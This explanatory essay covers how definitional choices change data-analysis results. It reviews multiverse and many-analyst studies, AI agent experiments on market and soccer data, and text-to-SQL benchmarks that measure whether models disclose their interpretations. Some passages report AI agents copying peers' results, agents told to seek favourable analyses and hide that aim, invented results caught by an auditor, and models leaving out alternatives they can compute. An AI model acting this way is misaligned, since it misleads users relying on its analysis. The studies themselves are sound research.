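Checks: code matches the definition; no comparison with county data
```

The user can read this without knowing SQL. She can also see that the second line conflicts with the third, because the recorder is interested in the whole county.

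## How much results change with the definition chosen

Tests can rule out a bad definition, but several good ones may remain. The owner of the wildlife log could still reasonably count rows, days or county checklists. If all three produce the same list of birds, she can use any of them. Otherwise, the list depends on which one she chooses, and no test can settle that choice.

Changing the definition can make a large difference to results. Xu and colleagues cite a comparison of four methods for calculating hospital death rates from the same 2.5 million discharges. The methods included between 28% and 95% of those discharges. Of 28 hospitals with higher-than-expected mortality by one method, 12 had lower-than-expected mortality by another.

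### From many analysts to the multiverse

Researchers first studied this problem with people, in many-analyst studies where independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) summarizes three of these studies. In one, 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and 20 found a significant effect. In another, 73 teams tested a hypothesis about social policy and disagreed even on the direction of the effect. The third, which took roughly 27 person-years of work, had 164 finance teams, whose estimates varied about as much from team to team as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis.

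In a multiverse analysis, a single researcher lists the defensible options for each choice, runs every combination and reports all the results. For "rare", three units (rows, days or animals), two periods (the past year or the whole log) and two cut-offs (five or ten) would give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 definitions. The drawback is that the list contains only the options the researcher thought of, whereas independent teams may think of others.

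### 150 agents and one set of market data

Gao and Xiao repeated the finance study with AI agents, systems in which a language model plans a task, writes code and runs it. They used 150 Claude Code agents, 100 with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model and 50 with the larger Opus 4.6. Each agent had the same data, about seven billion rows of trades and price quotes from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. The agents worked in isolation because, in trial runs without isolation, some had found and copied other agents' results.

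The instructions named six properties of the market. For each one, an agent had to propose a measure, estimate its average change per year and test whether the change differed from zero. As with "flag the rare species", the agent had to decide what each term meant in the data.

In the table, the spread is the gap between the prices at which traders offer to buy and to sell, and price impact is how far a trade moves the price. The middle column gives the width of the range containing the middle half of the agents' estimates. "Log or level" means fitting the trend to the logarithm of a value or to the value itself.

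| Property | Median change per year | Width of middle half (percentage points) | Most influential choice | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Quoted spread | −6.21% | 0.43 | Log or level | 88% |
| Realized spread | 4.75% | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Volume | 5.84% | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
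| Volatility | 3.08% | 0.54 | Log or level | 21% |
| Price impact | −10.31% | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% |

The agents disagreed most about volume. Those that counted dollars traded found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6% a year. Both can be true because the share price rose. If 100 million shares trade at $200 on one day and 80 million trade at $500 on a later day, volume falls by 20% in shares but doubles in dollars. Among agents that chose the same unit, the middle half of the estimates spanned no more than 0.25 percentage points.

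All 150 volume estimates were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But a significance test estimates how easily chance could produce a result under one definition, so it can't show whether another definition would reverse the answer.

Agents could disagree about market efficiency even when they chose the same kind of measure. Many used autocorrelation, which measures how well one price change predicts the next and should be close to zero in an efficient market. Some agents tracked its signed value and others its absolute value, which is the distance from zero. The median estimate was +1.6% a year with one method and −0.6% with the other. If autocorrelation moves from −0.04 to +0.02, for example, the signed value rises but the absolute value halves, which means the market has become more efficient.

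A choice can also explain most of the disagreement between estimates while changing the answer little. The choice between log and level accounts for 88% of the variance in estimates for the quoted spread, but those estimates center on a fall of about 6%, and the middle half lie within 0.43 points of each other. Estimates for the realized spread disagree much more, and no single choice explains more than 14% of the variance. To tell a user which choice matters, an assistant therefore needs to consider how much each choice changes the answer as well as its share of the variance.

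#### Review and imitation

Two AI reviewers then wrote critiques of each report, and the agents revised their work. Although 42% of agents changed their measure, the width of the range containing the middle half of results changed by less than 11% for every property. For volume, 41% of the agents moved towards the median and 40% moved away from it.

In a final round, each agent read the five highest-rated reports and revised again. This had a much larger effect. Where agents converged on a type of measure, the spread among those using it fell by 80% to 99%. The spread among all agents fell for some properties and grew for others, because many agents also switched to a different type of measure.

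Gao and Xiao attribute most of this convergence to imitation. For volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the top reports had contained a decisive argument for either unit, most of the switching should have been in one direction. For market efficiency, the top reports used the variance ratio, which compares price variation over longer and shorter intervals, and 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to it. A better argument for the variance ratio could explain this, but the two-way switching on volume makes that explanation less convincing.

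### Differences between models and between prompts

The measure an agent chose depended heavily on its model. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation and all the Opus agents used variance ratios. The distributions of estimates from the two models differed significantly for all six properties. A user who switches to a larger model may therefore get a different definition.

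In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) varied the prompt as well as the model. They used the soccer data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a long-running survey of American voters. Unlike Gao and Xiao, they fixed the quantity that every agent had to estimate, such as the difference in the probability of a red card. The agents still had to choose which data to exclude, which other variables to include and how to calculate uncertainty.

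Four models from 2025 each did the analyses under five versions of the prompt, or personas. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as probably true. The fourth told the agent to search for the most favourable defensible analysis, and the fifth pushed this further and told it not to mention the aim in its report. A separate AI auditor checked the record of each run for invented results and faulty methods. It passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs, or 67%.

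On the voter survey, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points between the most sceptical persona and the one most determined to find support. On the programming trial, it differed by 66 points. Most of this difference came from the instructions to search for support, while describing the hypothesis as true or false had a modest effect. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs from the two personas told to search for support, compared with 21% to 23% for the others. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

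These instructions were much more extreme than an ordinary request, so the 66 points are not an estimate of the effect of careless wording. But Bertran and colleagues do draw a parallel with everyday requests for an assistant to find evidence for something. A manager who says "show me that our important customers are leaving" gives the assistant a reason to prefer definitions of "important" and "leaving" that produce that result.

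In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers gave agents one human team's documented method from the soccer study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original figure. This suggests that writing down a definition can remove much of the variation between analysts, though the experiment used only one team's method.

### Choices that a checklist misses

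A multiverse analysis needs a list of choices, which may be incomplete. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) tried to recover the choices from finished work instead. Their system uses language models to read the code and reports, extract each decision, and group the alternatives for the same decision. They applied it to analyses of the soccer data, 204 by AI from Bertran and colleagues' experiment and 19 by human teams, and found 317 choices with a total of 777 options.

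Most of these choices came up in only a few analyses, and analysts settled many others in nearly the same way. To find the ones that mattered more widely, the researchers calculated an effective number of options:

effective options = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

Each *p* is the share of analyses that took one option. Analyses that never faced the choice count as taking an option of their own. An even split between two options gives 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2 effective options. If 95% take the same option, there are about 1.1 effective options, so the choice is almost settled. Only 17 choices had more than 1.5 effective options and came up in at least a quarter of the analyses.

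The researchers then tried to predict whether each AI analysis would support the hypothesis from the choices it contained. On analyses held back from the fitting, the choices accounted for about 29% of the variation. The method for calculating standard errors contributed most, but the treatment of players with a medium skin tone also contributed. The hypothesis compares dark with light skin, so analysts had to decide how to classify these borderline cases, as they would for "tall" or "rare". The choices were not randomly assigned and tend to occur together, so the figures show which choices were associated with different conclusions but not the effect of changing any one choice.

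Bertran and colleagues had sorted the choices in the same AI analyses into a fixed list of 21 categories, but a third of the 1,120 items they extracted did not fit. Balaji and colleagues found that 60% of the most common decision points in their own results matched nothing on that list, including some that came up in more than half of the analyses. A common choice does not always affect the conclusion, but Balaji and colleagues note that Bertran and colleagues give an example of an unlisted decision that did.

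The seven decisions for defining "rare" are also a fixed checklist, and they omit some choices, such as whether to count sightings that the user marked as uncertain. That choice could easily determine whether a species with six rows is flagged. An assistant can start with such a list and then check the data columns and its own code for choices that the list omits.

### Public debt and economic growth

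A dispute in economics shows why it is important to separate choices from errors. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper on government debt and growth in 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009. They grouped each country's years by public debt as a share of annual output. For the highest category, with debt above 90% of output, they reported average growth of −0.1% a year. Politicians cited the paper to support spending cuts.

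Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, obtained the original spreadsheet and calculated 2.2% instead. They corrected the data by adding five countries that a spreadsheet formula had left out and several missing years from the late 1940s for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. They also changed the method of averaging. Reinhart and Rogoff had averaged growth within each country and then averaged those results across countries, whereas Herndon and colleagues gave every year of high debt in any country the same weight.

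Their paper also reports what happens when only one of these things changes.

| Data | Average by country | Average by year |
|---|---|---|
| With the spreadsheet error and missing years | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Full data | 1.9% | 2.2% |

(A copying error accounts for the remaining difference between 0.0% and the published −0.1%.)

With the full data, the choice between averaging by country and by year changes the result by 0.3 percentage points. With the faulty data, it changes the result by 1.7 points. The main reason is New Zealand. Its growth in 1951 was −7.6%, and this was its only high-debt year left in the faulty data. Averaging by country made that year one of seven country averages:

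−7.6 / 7 = −1.1 points

Averaging by year made it one of 71 years:

−7.6 / 71 = −0.1 points

The full data contain five high-debt years for New Zealand, with average growth of 2.6%, so the country no longer pulls the average down.

How much of the dispute was about averaging therefore depends on which change is made first. Correcting the data first makes the data account for 1.9 points and the averaging for 0.3, while changing the averaging first makes the averaging account for 1.7 points and the data for 0.5. Nobody defends the spreadsheet error, so the comparison with the full data better shows the effect of the averaging method, which is still open to debate. Xu and colleagues use the contrast between −0.1% and 2.2% to illustrate how small choices in a calculation can change a finding, but most of that contrast disappears once the data are complete.

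Both ways of averaging are defensible. Averaging by year describes a typical year of high debt, while averaging by country describes a typical country that has had high debt. The Daily Beast's *Rogoff and Reinhart Respond* quotes the two economists saying their method "seems perfectly natural to us". Herndon and colleagues consider it inappropriate because one year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in Britain. But they acknowledge a possible counterargument, that growth in one year is related to growth in the next, so 19 consecutive British years don't provide 19 times as much information as a single year.

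Reinhart and Rogoff's *Errata* (2013), which keeps the average by country, gives a corrected figure of 2.0% with one series of historical data for New Zealand and 1.0% with another. Changing the source for one country moved the result more than changing the averaging method did in the full data. Using a median would have limited the distortion, as it did for the list of withdrawals. The published median for the highest category was 1.6%.

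Whether the definition matters also depends on the question. In all four combinations in the table, average growth was lower above 90% debt than in the category just below it. With the full data, it fell from 3.2% to 2.2% when averaged by year and from 3.0% to 1.9% when averaged by country. The choice of combination therefore changes the answer to whether growth stopped in high-debt years, but not to whether it was lower. Neither comparison shows that debt caused the slower growth, since a recession can also increase debt.

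### Measuring the dependence for an ordinary request

The answer to an everyday database question can also depend on the definition chosen. Xu and colleagues examined the development questions in BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark, and found 156, about one in ten, whose answers changed under another interpretation. On 79 such questions where both interpretations were valid, accepting either answer raised the accuracy of four models from 25% to 57%.

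An assistant can run the same kind of check on a user's request. It lists the defensible definitions, runs each one and compares the results. For a single number, it can report the range and whether the sign changes. For a list, it can calculate the overlap:

overlap = items in both lists / items in at least one list

The overlap, called the Jaccard index, is 1 if two lists are identical and 0 if they have no items in common. Spearman's rank correlation can measure how closely two complete rankings agree, as it did earlier for the wildlife log and the county checklists.

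Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant for the three most important customers out of eight. The assistant considers three definitions of importance: spending last year, number of orders last year, and spending over the past five years. The figures are invented.

| Customer | Spent last year | Orders last year | Spent in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $90,000 | 2 | $95,000 |
| B | $60,000 | 12 | $280,000 |
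| C | $50,000 | 10 | $240,000 |
| D | $40,000 | 24 | $150,000 |
| E | $30,000 | 6 | $300,000 |
| F | $20,000 | 30 | $70,000 |
| G | $10,000 | 4 | $40,000 |
| H | $5,000 | 1 | $20,000 |

The top three are A, B and C by last year's spending, F, D and B by orders, and E, B and C by five-year spending. The first and third lists share two customers out of the four that appear in either, so their overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. For the rankings of all eight customers by the same two definitions, the squared differences in rank add up to 32, and the correlation is:

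1 − (6 × 32) / (8 × 63) = 0.62

| Definitions compared | Overlap of top three | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's spending and orders | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Last year's spending and five-year spending | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Orders and five-year spending | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The choice between spending and orders matters more here than the choice of period. B is on all three lists, so the manager can call B first without deciding what "important" means. The other two places depend on the definition. A, for instance, spent a lot last year but placed only two orders, and had spent very little before then.

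Overlap and correlation can give different pictures of how closely two definitions agree. If the definitions differed only in which customer came third and which came fourth, the correlation would be 0.98 but the overlap of the top three would be 0.5. If they had the same top three but ranked the other five customers in opposite orders, the overlap would be 1 and the correlation 0.52. Overlap is more useful to the manager because she asked for three names, while correlation would matter more to someone who planned to work through the whole list.

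The results also depend on which definitions are compared. B appears on all three lists and C on two, but these counts are not probabilities that the customers are important. Adding two more definitions based on recent spending would probably put A on two more lists without adding much information. Including an irrelevant definition, such as alphabetical order, would make the answer look more dependent on the definition than it is.

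Gao and Xiao address this problem with a system that checks published research. One agent lists the possible choices in a study, and another decides which options are valid before anyone sees the results. Other agents then run the valid combinations and check the code. On ten published papers, the system judged 952 of 1,857 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The median cost was $56 per paper.

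In one of the papers, all 216 combinations gave an effect in the same direction as the published one, but statistical significance depended on the definition of the outcome. The effect was significant in 58% of the distinct results with the published definition and in 2% of those with an alternative. As with public debt, the data may support a conclusion about direction but not a stronger one. In another paper, 78% of the informative combinations pointed in the opposite direction from the published result.

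### Agreement between models

If better models all interpret a request in the same way, users will get consistent answers, but they may still need to compare definitions. Agreement has some value because a word may have a conventional meaning that most speakers would accept, and models that have learned the convention should converge on it. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage of their experiment with 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex models, the median change in the quoted spread was −6.2% a year, the same as for the Claude agents. That makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of one company's models.

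Agreement among the Codex agents made it harder to see that the result for volume still depended just as much on the definition. Of the 35 Codex agents, 34 counted shares. The middle half of the Codex agents' estimates spanned 1.7 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. Someone who had run only the Codex agents would have concluded that volume had clearly fallen. But the one Codex agent that counted dollars found a rise of 5.8%, close to the Claude agents' figure.

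Models from different companies can also default to the same definition. When Xu and colleagues asked two models from Anthropic and two from OpenAI for the "average rental price per day" of films, all four gave the average of the films' daily prices, one of two defensible calculations, as their main answer.

All 150 of Gao and Xiao's Claude agents estimated the yearly change by fitting a trend line. None tried the approach based on relative changes that 58% of the human teams used in the original study. The agents' instructions, which specified an average change per year, may have contributed to this. Balaji and colleagues provide some evidence against such a gap between AI and human choices, since adding the 19 human analyses to the 204 by AI did not greatly alter their map of the choices. However, 19 is a small number, and the system recovered choices less reliably from the human analyses.

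Asking a model to list the alternatives helps only if the list includes the ones that matter. An OpenAI model repeated Gao and Xiao's checks on the same ten papers. Where the two systems' options could be matched, their verdicts agreed 74% of the time on methods of estimation but only 60% on what to measure and in whom. For one paper, the OpenAI model did not propose a control for existing trends that the original check had applied throughout, so 46% of its combinations supported the published conclusion, compared with 10% in the original.

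Gao and Xiao recommend combining suggestions from several models, which should catch some omissions but not those that all the models share. A more direct way to test an answer the models agree on is to rerun the analysis with a reasonable definition that none of them chose. For volume, multiplying each trade's shares by its price would have been such a definition, and it would have changed the sign of the answer.

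## Whether models tell the user that they made a choice

A user can try a second definition only if she knows that the first answer depended on one. In the rental example, "the average rental price per day" was $2.00 when an assistant averaged the films' daily prices and $1.50 when it divided the average price by the average duration.

| Ability | In the rental example | How researchers can test it |
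|---|---|---|
| Noticing the choice | Recognizing that the phrase allows two calculations | Ask the model whether the request is ambiguous, or read its working |
| Computing each alternative | Getting both $2.00 and $1.50 | Ask for each calculation separately |
| Naming the choice | Telling the user that the phrase allows two calculations | Read the explanation in the answer |
| Giving the alternative result | Reporting the other figure as well | Run every query in the answer |

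An assistant that can't calculate $1.50 needs better SQL, but if it can calculate both figures and reports only $2.00, its SQL is already good enough, and a more capable model might also leave out the other figure. To tell the user that it made a choice, the assistant also has to do more than describe its method. "I averaged each film's daily price" is accurate, but a user who has never thought of the other calculation won't learn from that sentence that another one exists.

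### One choice, three requests

Xu and colleagues designed a test that distinguishes what a model can calculate from what it reports. For each choice, they wrote three requests that differ in a single phrase. In the film example, one request is for the average of each film's daily price, another is for the average price divided by the average duration, and the open request is only for the average rental price per day. A model that answers both specific requests correctly but gives one figure for the open request has failed to report the other figure, which it can calculate.

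Two of the four models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Sol, answered the open request without mentioning that there was a choice. GPT-6 Luna mentioned it but gave only one result, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave both results. Not mentioning the choice could easily mislead someone who wanted to compare film ratings. Among films rated G, PG and R in this database, the G films are the most expensive per day by one calculation ($0.668) and the cheapest by the other ($0.597).

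The full test has 204 such sets of requests on 12 databases. Two of the researchers reviewed the sets without seeing any model's answers and kept only those in which a reasonable analyst could mean either calculation. The researchers prompted the models to state any important assumption that the request didn't settle and to add SQL for other interpretations. Most users don't give such instructions, so models may well report fewer choices in everyday use.

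The models answered 80% to 98% of the specific requests correctly. Among the sets where a model answered both specific requests correctly, Sonnet 5.5 returned both results for the open request in 58%, GPT-6 Sol in 48%, Haiku 4.5 in 31% and GPT-6 Luna in 15%. The models named the choice in 38% to 70% of all 204 sets. They could usually calculate a result they had left out. When the researchers asked for that result alone, the models calculated it correctly in 72% to 94% of cases, depending on the model.

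Some responses told the user about the choice but gave the result for only one option. Among the sets in which a model named the choice and could calculate both results, this happened in 10% to 65%, depending on the model, and most often with GPT-6 Luna. The user then has to ask for the other result.

No model raised the choice in more than one of the 204 specific requests, where the user had already settled it. When a model stated which calculation it had used, the statement matched its SQL in at least 99% of responses. By contrast, the models that Trienes and colleagues studied described their own standards of importance poorly. Users can therefore usually rely on such a statement, at least when the metric is a query.

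Repeating a request shows the user both calculations less often than a single answer with an explanation does. On 55 of the sets, Xu and colleagues collected five SQL-only answers from each model. For every model, the five answers included both calculations in at most 14 sets. When Sonnet 5.5 answered once per set and included an explanation, it gave both in 34.

### Why ties and counting units go unreported

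The models reported some kinds of choice much less often than others. Sonnet 5.5 returned both results for 68% of the sets about the level of averaging, as in the rental example, and for 43% of those about counting units. It did so for only one of the 22 sets about ties that it could compute, and no other model did better on ties.

A tie shows how a choice can disappear into the code. BIRD, the text-to-SQL benchmark, includes the question "Who is the tallest superhero?" A model might answer it with a query like this:

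```
SELECT name FROM superheroes
ORDER BY height DESC LIMIT 1;
```

The query sorts the heroes by height and keeps one row. Two heroes tie for tallest, so the query drops one of them. The user didn't mention a limit, and the result doesn't show that a hero is missing.

The choice of what to count can have a larger effect. Another BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a particular bank. A query has to join the accounts table to the transactions table, so an account with forty matching transactions appears in forty rows. Counting the rows gives 2,260 and counting each account once gives 55, though the two SQL queries differ by little more than the word `DISTINCT`.

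Xu and colleagues say the rates are low because the request has no words for these parts of the query. Their results for cut-offs fit this explanation. Most of those requests gave a number "as the cutoff" without saying whether the number itself was included, and the models returned both versions in 115 of the 159 cases (72%) in which they could compute both. But cut-offs also differ in that the word "cutoff" almost points to the ambiguity, and writing the second version only requires changing "greater than" to "at least". The experiment doesn't show how much each of these differences contributed.

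On ties and counting, the models also favored the simpler query, choosing it in 76% to 91% of the cases where their main answer matched one of the two interpretations. Benchmark answers usually use the simpler query too, so Xu and colleagues can't tell whether the models were following a convention or just writing shorter SQL.

### Recognizing ambiguity without acting on it

A model that doesn't mention a choice may have recognised it without reporting it, or may not have recognised it at all. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested recognition and behaviour separately, using 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection based on real Google searches. An example of the ambiguity they studied is "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

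The researchers first asked ten models whether each question was ambiguous. Most of the models recognized roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions, although GPT-4 recognized no more than 27%. When the researchers simply asked the same models the questions, they nearly always got an answer. No model included a clarifying question in more than about 5% of its responses to ambiguous questions.

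The recognition scores somewhat overstate how well the models recognized ambiguity. Many models also called clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would get a perfect score on the ambiguous ones. Asking "Is this ambiguous?" also gives the model a strong hint that something might be wrong, which it wouldn't get from an ordinary question.

Su and Cardie recorded whether a response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. A response that listed all three versions of *Annie* with their actresses would count as an answer, even though it would tell the user about the ambiguity. The study is therefore good evidence that the models' responses seldom included a clarifying question, but not that they seldom reported a choice in some other way. All ten models are also old by now.

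In a second condition, the models received Wikipedia passages along with each question. Their average accuracy rose from 46% to 55% on the ambiguous questions and from 54% to 67% on the clear ones, but they asked clarifying questions even less often. The passages didn't generally help models recognize ambiguous questions, and some models got worse at it. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. A wildlife log may have the same effect on an assistant, because it always contains something to count, but the experiment didn't include tables of data.

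It is also easier to recognize that a request is ambiguous than to find every choice it leaves open. Hu and colleagues asked models to list every ambiguous phrase in a database question, along with the phrase's possible interpretations. GPT-6 Sol found everything on the annotators' list in 41% of tasks. GPT-5 did so in 61% at its highest reasoning setting, but its complete lists all included extra items, so none matched the annotators' list exactly. The three models examined more closely all did poorly at finding ambiguities about how to calculate a result. The models that Xu and colleagues studied may therefore sometimes have failed to mention a choice because they didn't notice it.

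An agent's visible working shows more directly what it noticed. *Ambig-DS* (2026) tested agents on data-science tasks that left out an important detail. In one of its two groups of tasks, Gemini 3 Flash mentioned the ambiguity while working in 64% of its runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 2%, and GPT-5.4 Nano in none. Yet in both groups, at most 4% of any agent's final answers presented its choice as an assumption the user could change.

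The 4% excludes answers that stated the choice without inviting a correction, so some of the other answers also mentioned it. Even so, Gemini 3 Flash often wrote down the problem while working, then left the one thing the user could have acted on out of its final answer.

### Missing details in research questions

A missing detail can be harder to notice than a word with two meanings. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains that the competing meanings of an ambiguous phrase are present in the request, but nothing in the request shows that a fact is missing. A model can fill the gap with a plausible value and give a confident answer. In a long task, a value assumed at the beginning affects every later step, and the user may not discover the assumption until she reads the result.

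Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, which focuses on deep research agents that search the web repeatedly and write long reports. To learn what people leave out of their questions, they collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and one of these agents. They compared each initial question with the version the researcher reworded after the agent answered. In 176 pairs, the reworded question contained information that the initial one lacked.

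| Missing from the initial question | Share of the 176 pairs | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 45% | Period, place, population or field |
| Terminology | 37% | The exact technical term or name |
| Preferences | 33% | Criteria, comparisons or format of the answer |

Some questions lacked more than one of these, so the shares overlap. Scope plays the same role in a research question as the comparison class and time window do in defining "rare". When Su and Cardie's models explained why a question was ambiguous, they mentioned scope much less often than people did.

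Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks, or made it less specific. In one question about drugs, for example, they replaced "non-aspirin NSAIDs" with "pain relievers". Three agents answered the complete and reduced versions, and an AI judge scored both answers by how well they met the needs expressed in the complete question.

Scores fell substantially for most agents and benchmarks when the question lacked scope or exact terms, and usually fell less when it lacked preferences. For the two agents whose reports had citations to check, the share of cited documents that supported the claims did not fall significantly even when the question lacked all three.

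The drug example shows how both results can be true. Aspirin is a pain reliever, so a report on "pain relievers" could describe several aspirin studies accurately and cite them correctly, but it would be of little use to a researcher who wanted to exclude aspirin. Checking the citations wouldn't reveal this problem, just as checking the SQL doesn't reveal a choice the model made without telling the user.

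When a question lacked its scope, the agents' searches also relied less on the user's words and more on terms that appeared neither in the question nor in anything the agents had found so far. Wen and colleagues think the agents filled in the missing scope with what they had learned in training. When all three kinds of information were missing, the agents found more new documents but did not use them more in later searches.

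#### Runs that stated an assumption

Wen and colleagues sorted the responses to the reduced questions into three groups. In some runs the agent asked for clarification, in others it stated an assumption and carried on, and in the rest it showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. The third outcome was the most common for every agent.

In three of the four conditions, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more points than runs in which it noticed nothing. The agents decided when to state an assumption, and Wen and colleagues suggest that they may have done so mainly when the gap in the question was large. The larger losses therefore may not mean that stating assumptions makes answers worse.

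An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a small gap costs 5 points and a large gap costs 20, whether or not the agent states an assumption. An agent answers 100 questions of each kind, and it states an assumption for 10 of those with small gaps and 60 of those with large gaps. The average losses are:

with a stated assumption: (10 × 5 + 60 × 20) / 70 = 17.9 points

without one: (90 × 5 + 40 × 20) / 130 = 9.6 points

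The runs with stated assumptions lose almost twice as much, although stating the assumption had no effect. To measure its real effect, researchers could give the agent the same questions and randomly instruct it either to state its assumptions or not to mention them.

The scores also leave out the main benefit of a stated assumption, because they measure how well the report meets the original need and not how quickly a reader can see that it doesn't. If a report begins "I have assumed that you want to include aspirin", the researcher can correct the assumption before she reads any further.

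### Rewards for direct answers

A common explanation for this behaviour is that training rewards it. In preference training, raters typically compare possible responses to the same message. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) point out in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that raters see only the next response, not how the conversation would continue. If someone asks about "football", a clarifying question about which sport they mean looks incomplete beside a full answer about one of them. The rater can't see how much better the answer would be after the user replied.

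The researchers tested a different way of assigning preferences. They simulated users with different meanings in mind, had each one answer the clarifying question, and judged the model by its next answer. On three small models, answers matched what the users wanted 4% to 5% better than with ordinary preference labels. The method also made a model slightly better at deciding when it needed to ask a question.

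The experiment shows that preferences based on the later answer can teach a model to ask more usefully. It doesn't show that ordinary preferences are why commercial models rarely ask, an idea Zhang and colleagues present as speculation. *STaR-GATE* (2024) cites an earlier finding that preference training correlates with fewer follow-up questions, which is consistent with the idea but doesn't prove it. Su and Cardie also blame the rewards but don't test that explanation.

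The explanation fits clarifying questions better than Xu and colleagues' results. A response that says "$2.00, or $1.50 if you divide the averages" is complete, so a rater has no obvious reason to prefer one that says only "$2.00". Raters might prefer the shorter response because it looks more confident, but none of these studies tested this.

### Benchmarks with one reference answer

Developers compare models on benchmarks, and most text-to-SQL benchmarks accept only one result per question. If a question allows two calculations, a model that happens to pick the one used in the benchmark gets full marks even if it doesn't mention the other, while a model that leads with the other gets no marks even if it explains the choice.

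On the 79 BIRD questions with two accepted interpretations, the benchmark marked 236 of the four models' answers wrong, but 99 of those were correct under the other interpretation. Accepting both interpretations raised accuracy from 25% to 57%. For example, one question asks for the cards with the highest cost in a set from a trading card game. The reference answer lists only one card, although twelve are tied. On 17 questions, all four models used the other interpretation, and BIRD marked all their answers wrong.

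Benchmarks differ on whether a question about a highest or lowest value should return one row or several when the wording leaves this open. BIRD's reference answers return a single row in more than 90% of such cases. Spider, another widely used benchmark, includes questions from two older collections whose reference answers return a single row in only 21 of 247 such cases. A model that habitually returns a single row would therefore tend to gain points on BIRD and lose them on these Spider questions.

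Vague words cause a similar problem in benchmarks that allow conversation. *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how the ratings of low-budget horror films relate to their budgets. The expected answer is a correlation of −0.1259, but neither the question nor the relevant passage of its source article defines "low-budget". To recover a definition, the researchers' system had a model write code, compare the result with the article and try other thresholds until the numbers matched, which happened at $1 million.

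In their test, an assistant can get this threshold by asking a simulated user what "low-budget" means. An assistant that instead picks $5 million, says so and calculates the correlation correctly will probably get a different number and fail. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge the problem of marking an assistant wrong when it has done everything right, so they have the simulated user rely on the code. This helps assistants that ask, but assistants still get no credit in the correctness score for clearly stating an assumption.

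These examples show that such benchmarks can't detect when a model makes a choice without saying so, and that they sometimes penalize a reasonable choice. The studies don't examine how developers use the benchmarks in training, so they can't show whether the benchmarks also cause models to leave their choices unstated. On BIRD's tie and counting questions, 90 of the four models' answers matched the other interpretation and only 37 matched the reference, which is some evidence that the models had not simply learned BIRD's conventions. It is easier to support the weaker claim that a developer who looks only at these scores would see no benefit from teaching a model to mention its choice.

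### What the tests leave out

Much of this evidence concerns choices that differ from the one in "flag the rare species".

| Test | Kinds of open choice | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Averaging, counting units, ties, missing values, whether a stated cut-off is included | Whether the answer names the choice and gives both results |
| Su and Cardie | Year, place, version, identity or scope in factual questions | Recognition and clarifying questions |
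| Wen and colleagues | Scope, terminology and preferences | Fit with the complete question, and signs of awareness |
| Hu and colleagues | Columns, tables, values and calculations, including some thresholds | Whether the model lists the choices and gets the final result |
| *BIRD-INTERACT* | Vague words, missing definitions and technical details | Whether the final SQL works after a conversation |
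| Dutta and colleagues | Choices made in published data analyses | The final answer and the quality of the conversation |

In the test by Xu and colleagues, the user has already given the cut-off as a number. A model has to decide whether "20 as the cutoff" includes 20, not whether a species becomes common at 5 records or 50. They also ran their analysis on 40 questions per model from the "vagueness" category of AMBROSIA, another benchmark of ambiguous database questions, and found that the models could compute about half of the interpretations they had missed. But "vagueness" there means that it is unclear which column or value a phrase refers to, so these questions don't test cut-offs for vague words either.

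Hu and colleagues' benchmark, ARCS, comes closer to testing whether models tell the user about their choices, because it includes words such as "young". The model has to identify the word as one that needs a number, and a simulated user then supplies it. This tests whether a model can recognize that a choice is needed when its instructions tell it to look, but not whether an assistant that has picked an age by itself would mention it.

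ARCS also leaves out phrases such as "good players", which Hu and colleagues considered too vague. They wrote a query for every combination of interpretations and spent about two and a half hours on each question, so they had a practical reason to exclude phrases whose interpretations can't all be listed. "Good players" could refer to points, defence, consistency or many other things, and "important customers" has the same problem. ARCS also fixes a rule for ties in advance, so it can't measure whether models report how they handle ties, the choice they reported least often in the other test.

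*BIRD-INTERACT* includes requests such as "find elderly people" that don't specify an age, but its score depends on whether the final query passes a set of tests. If the reference query used 60, an assistant that chose 65 and told the user would fail, while one that guessed 60 without telling the user could pass.

None of these tests measures how often an assistant that writes `COUNT(*) < 5` tells the user how it interpreted "rare". The existing results suggest reasons to expect either outcome. Unlike a tie, "rare" is visible in the request, and the models did better on choices that the wording pointed to. But "rare" is also an ordinary word that doesn't look like a gap in the instructions, and a model may turn it into a number as readily as it turns "tallest" into `LIMIT 1`.

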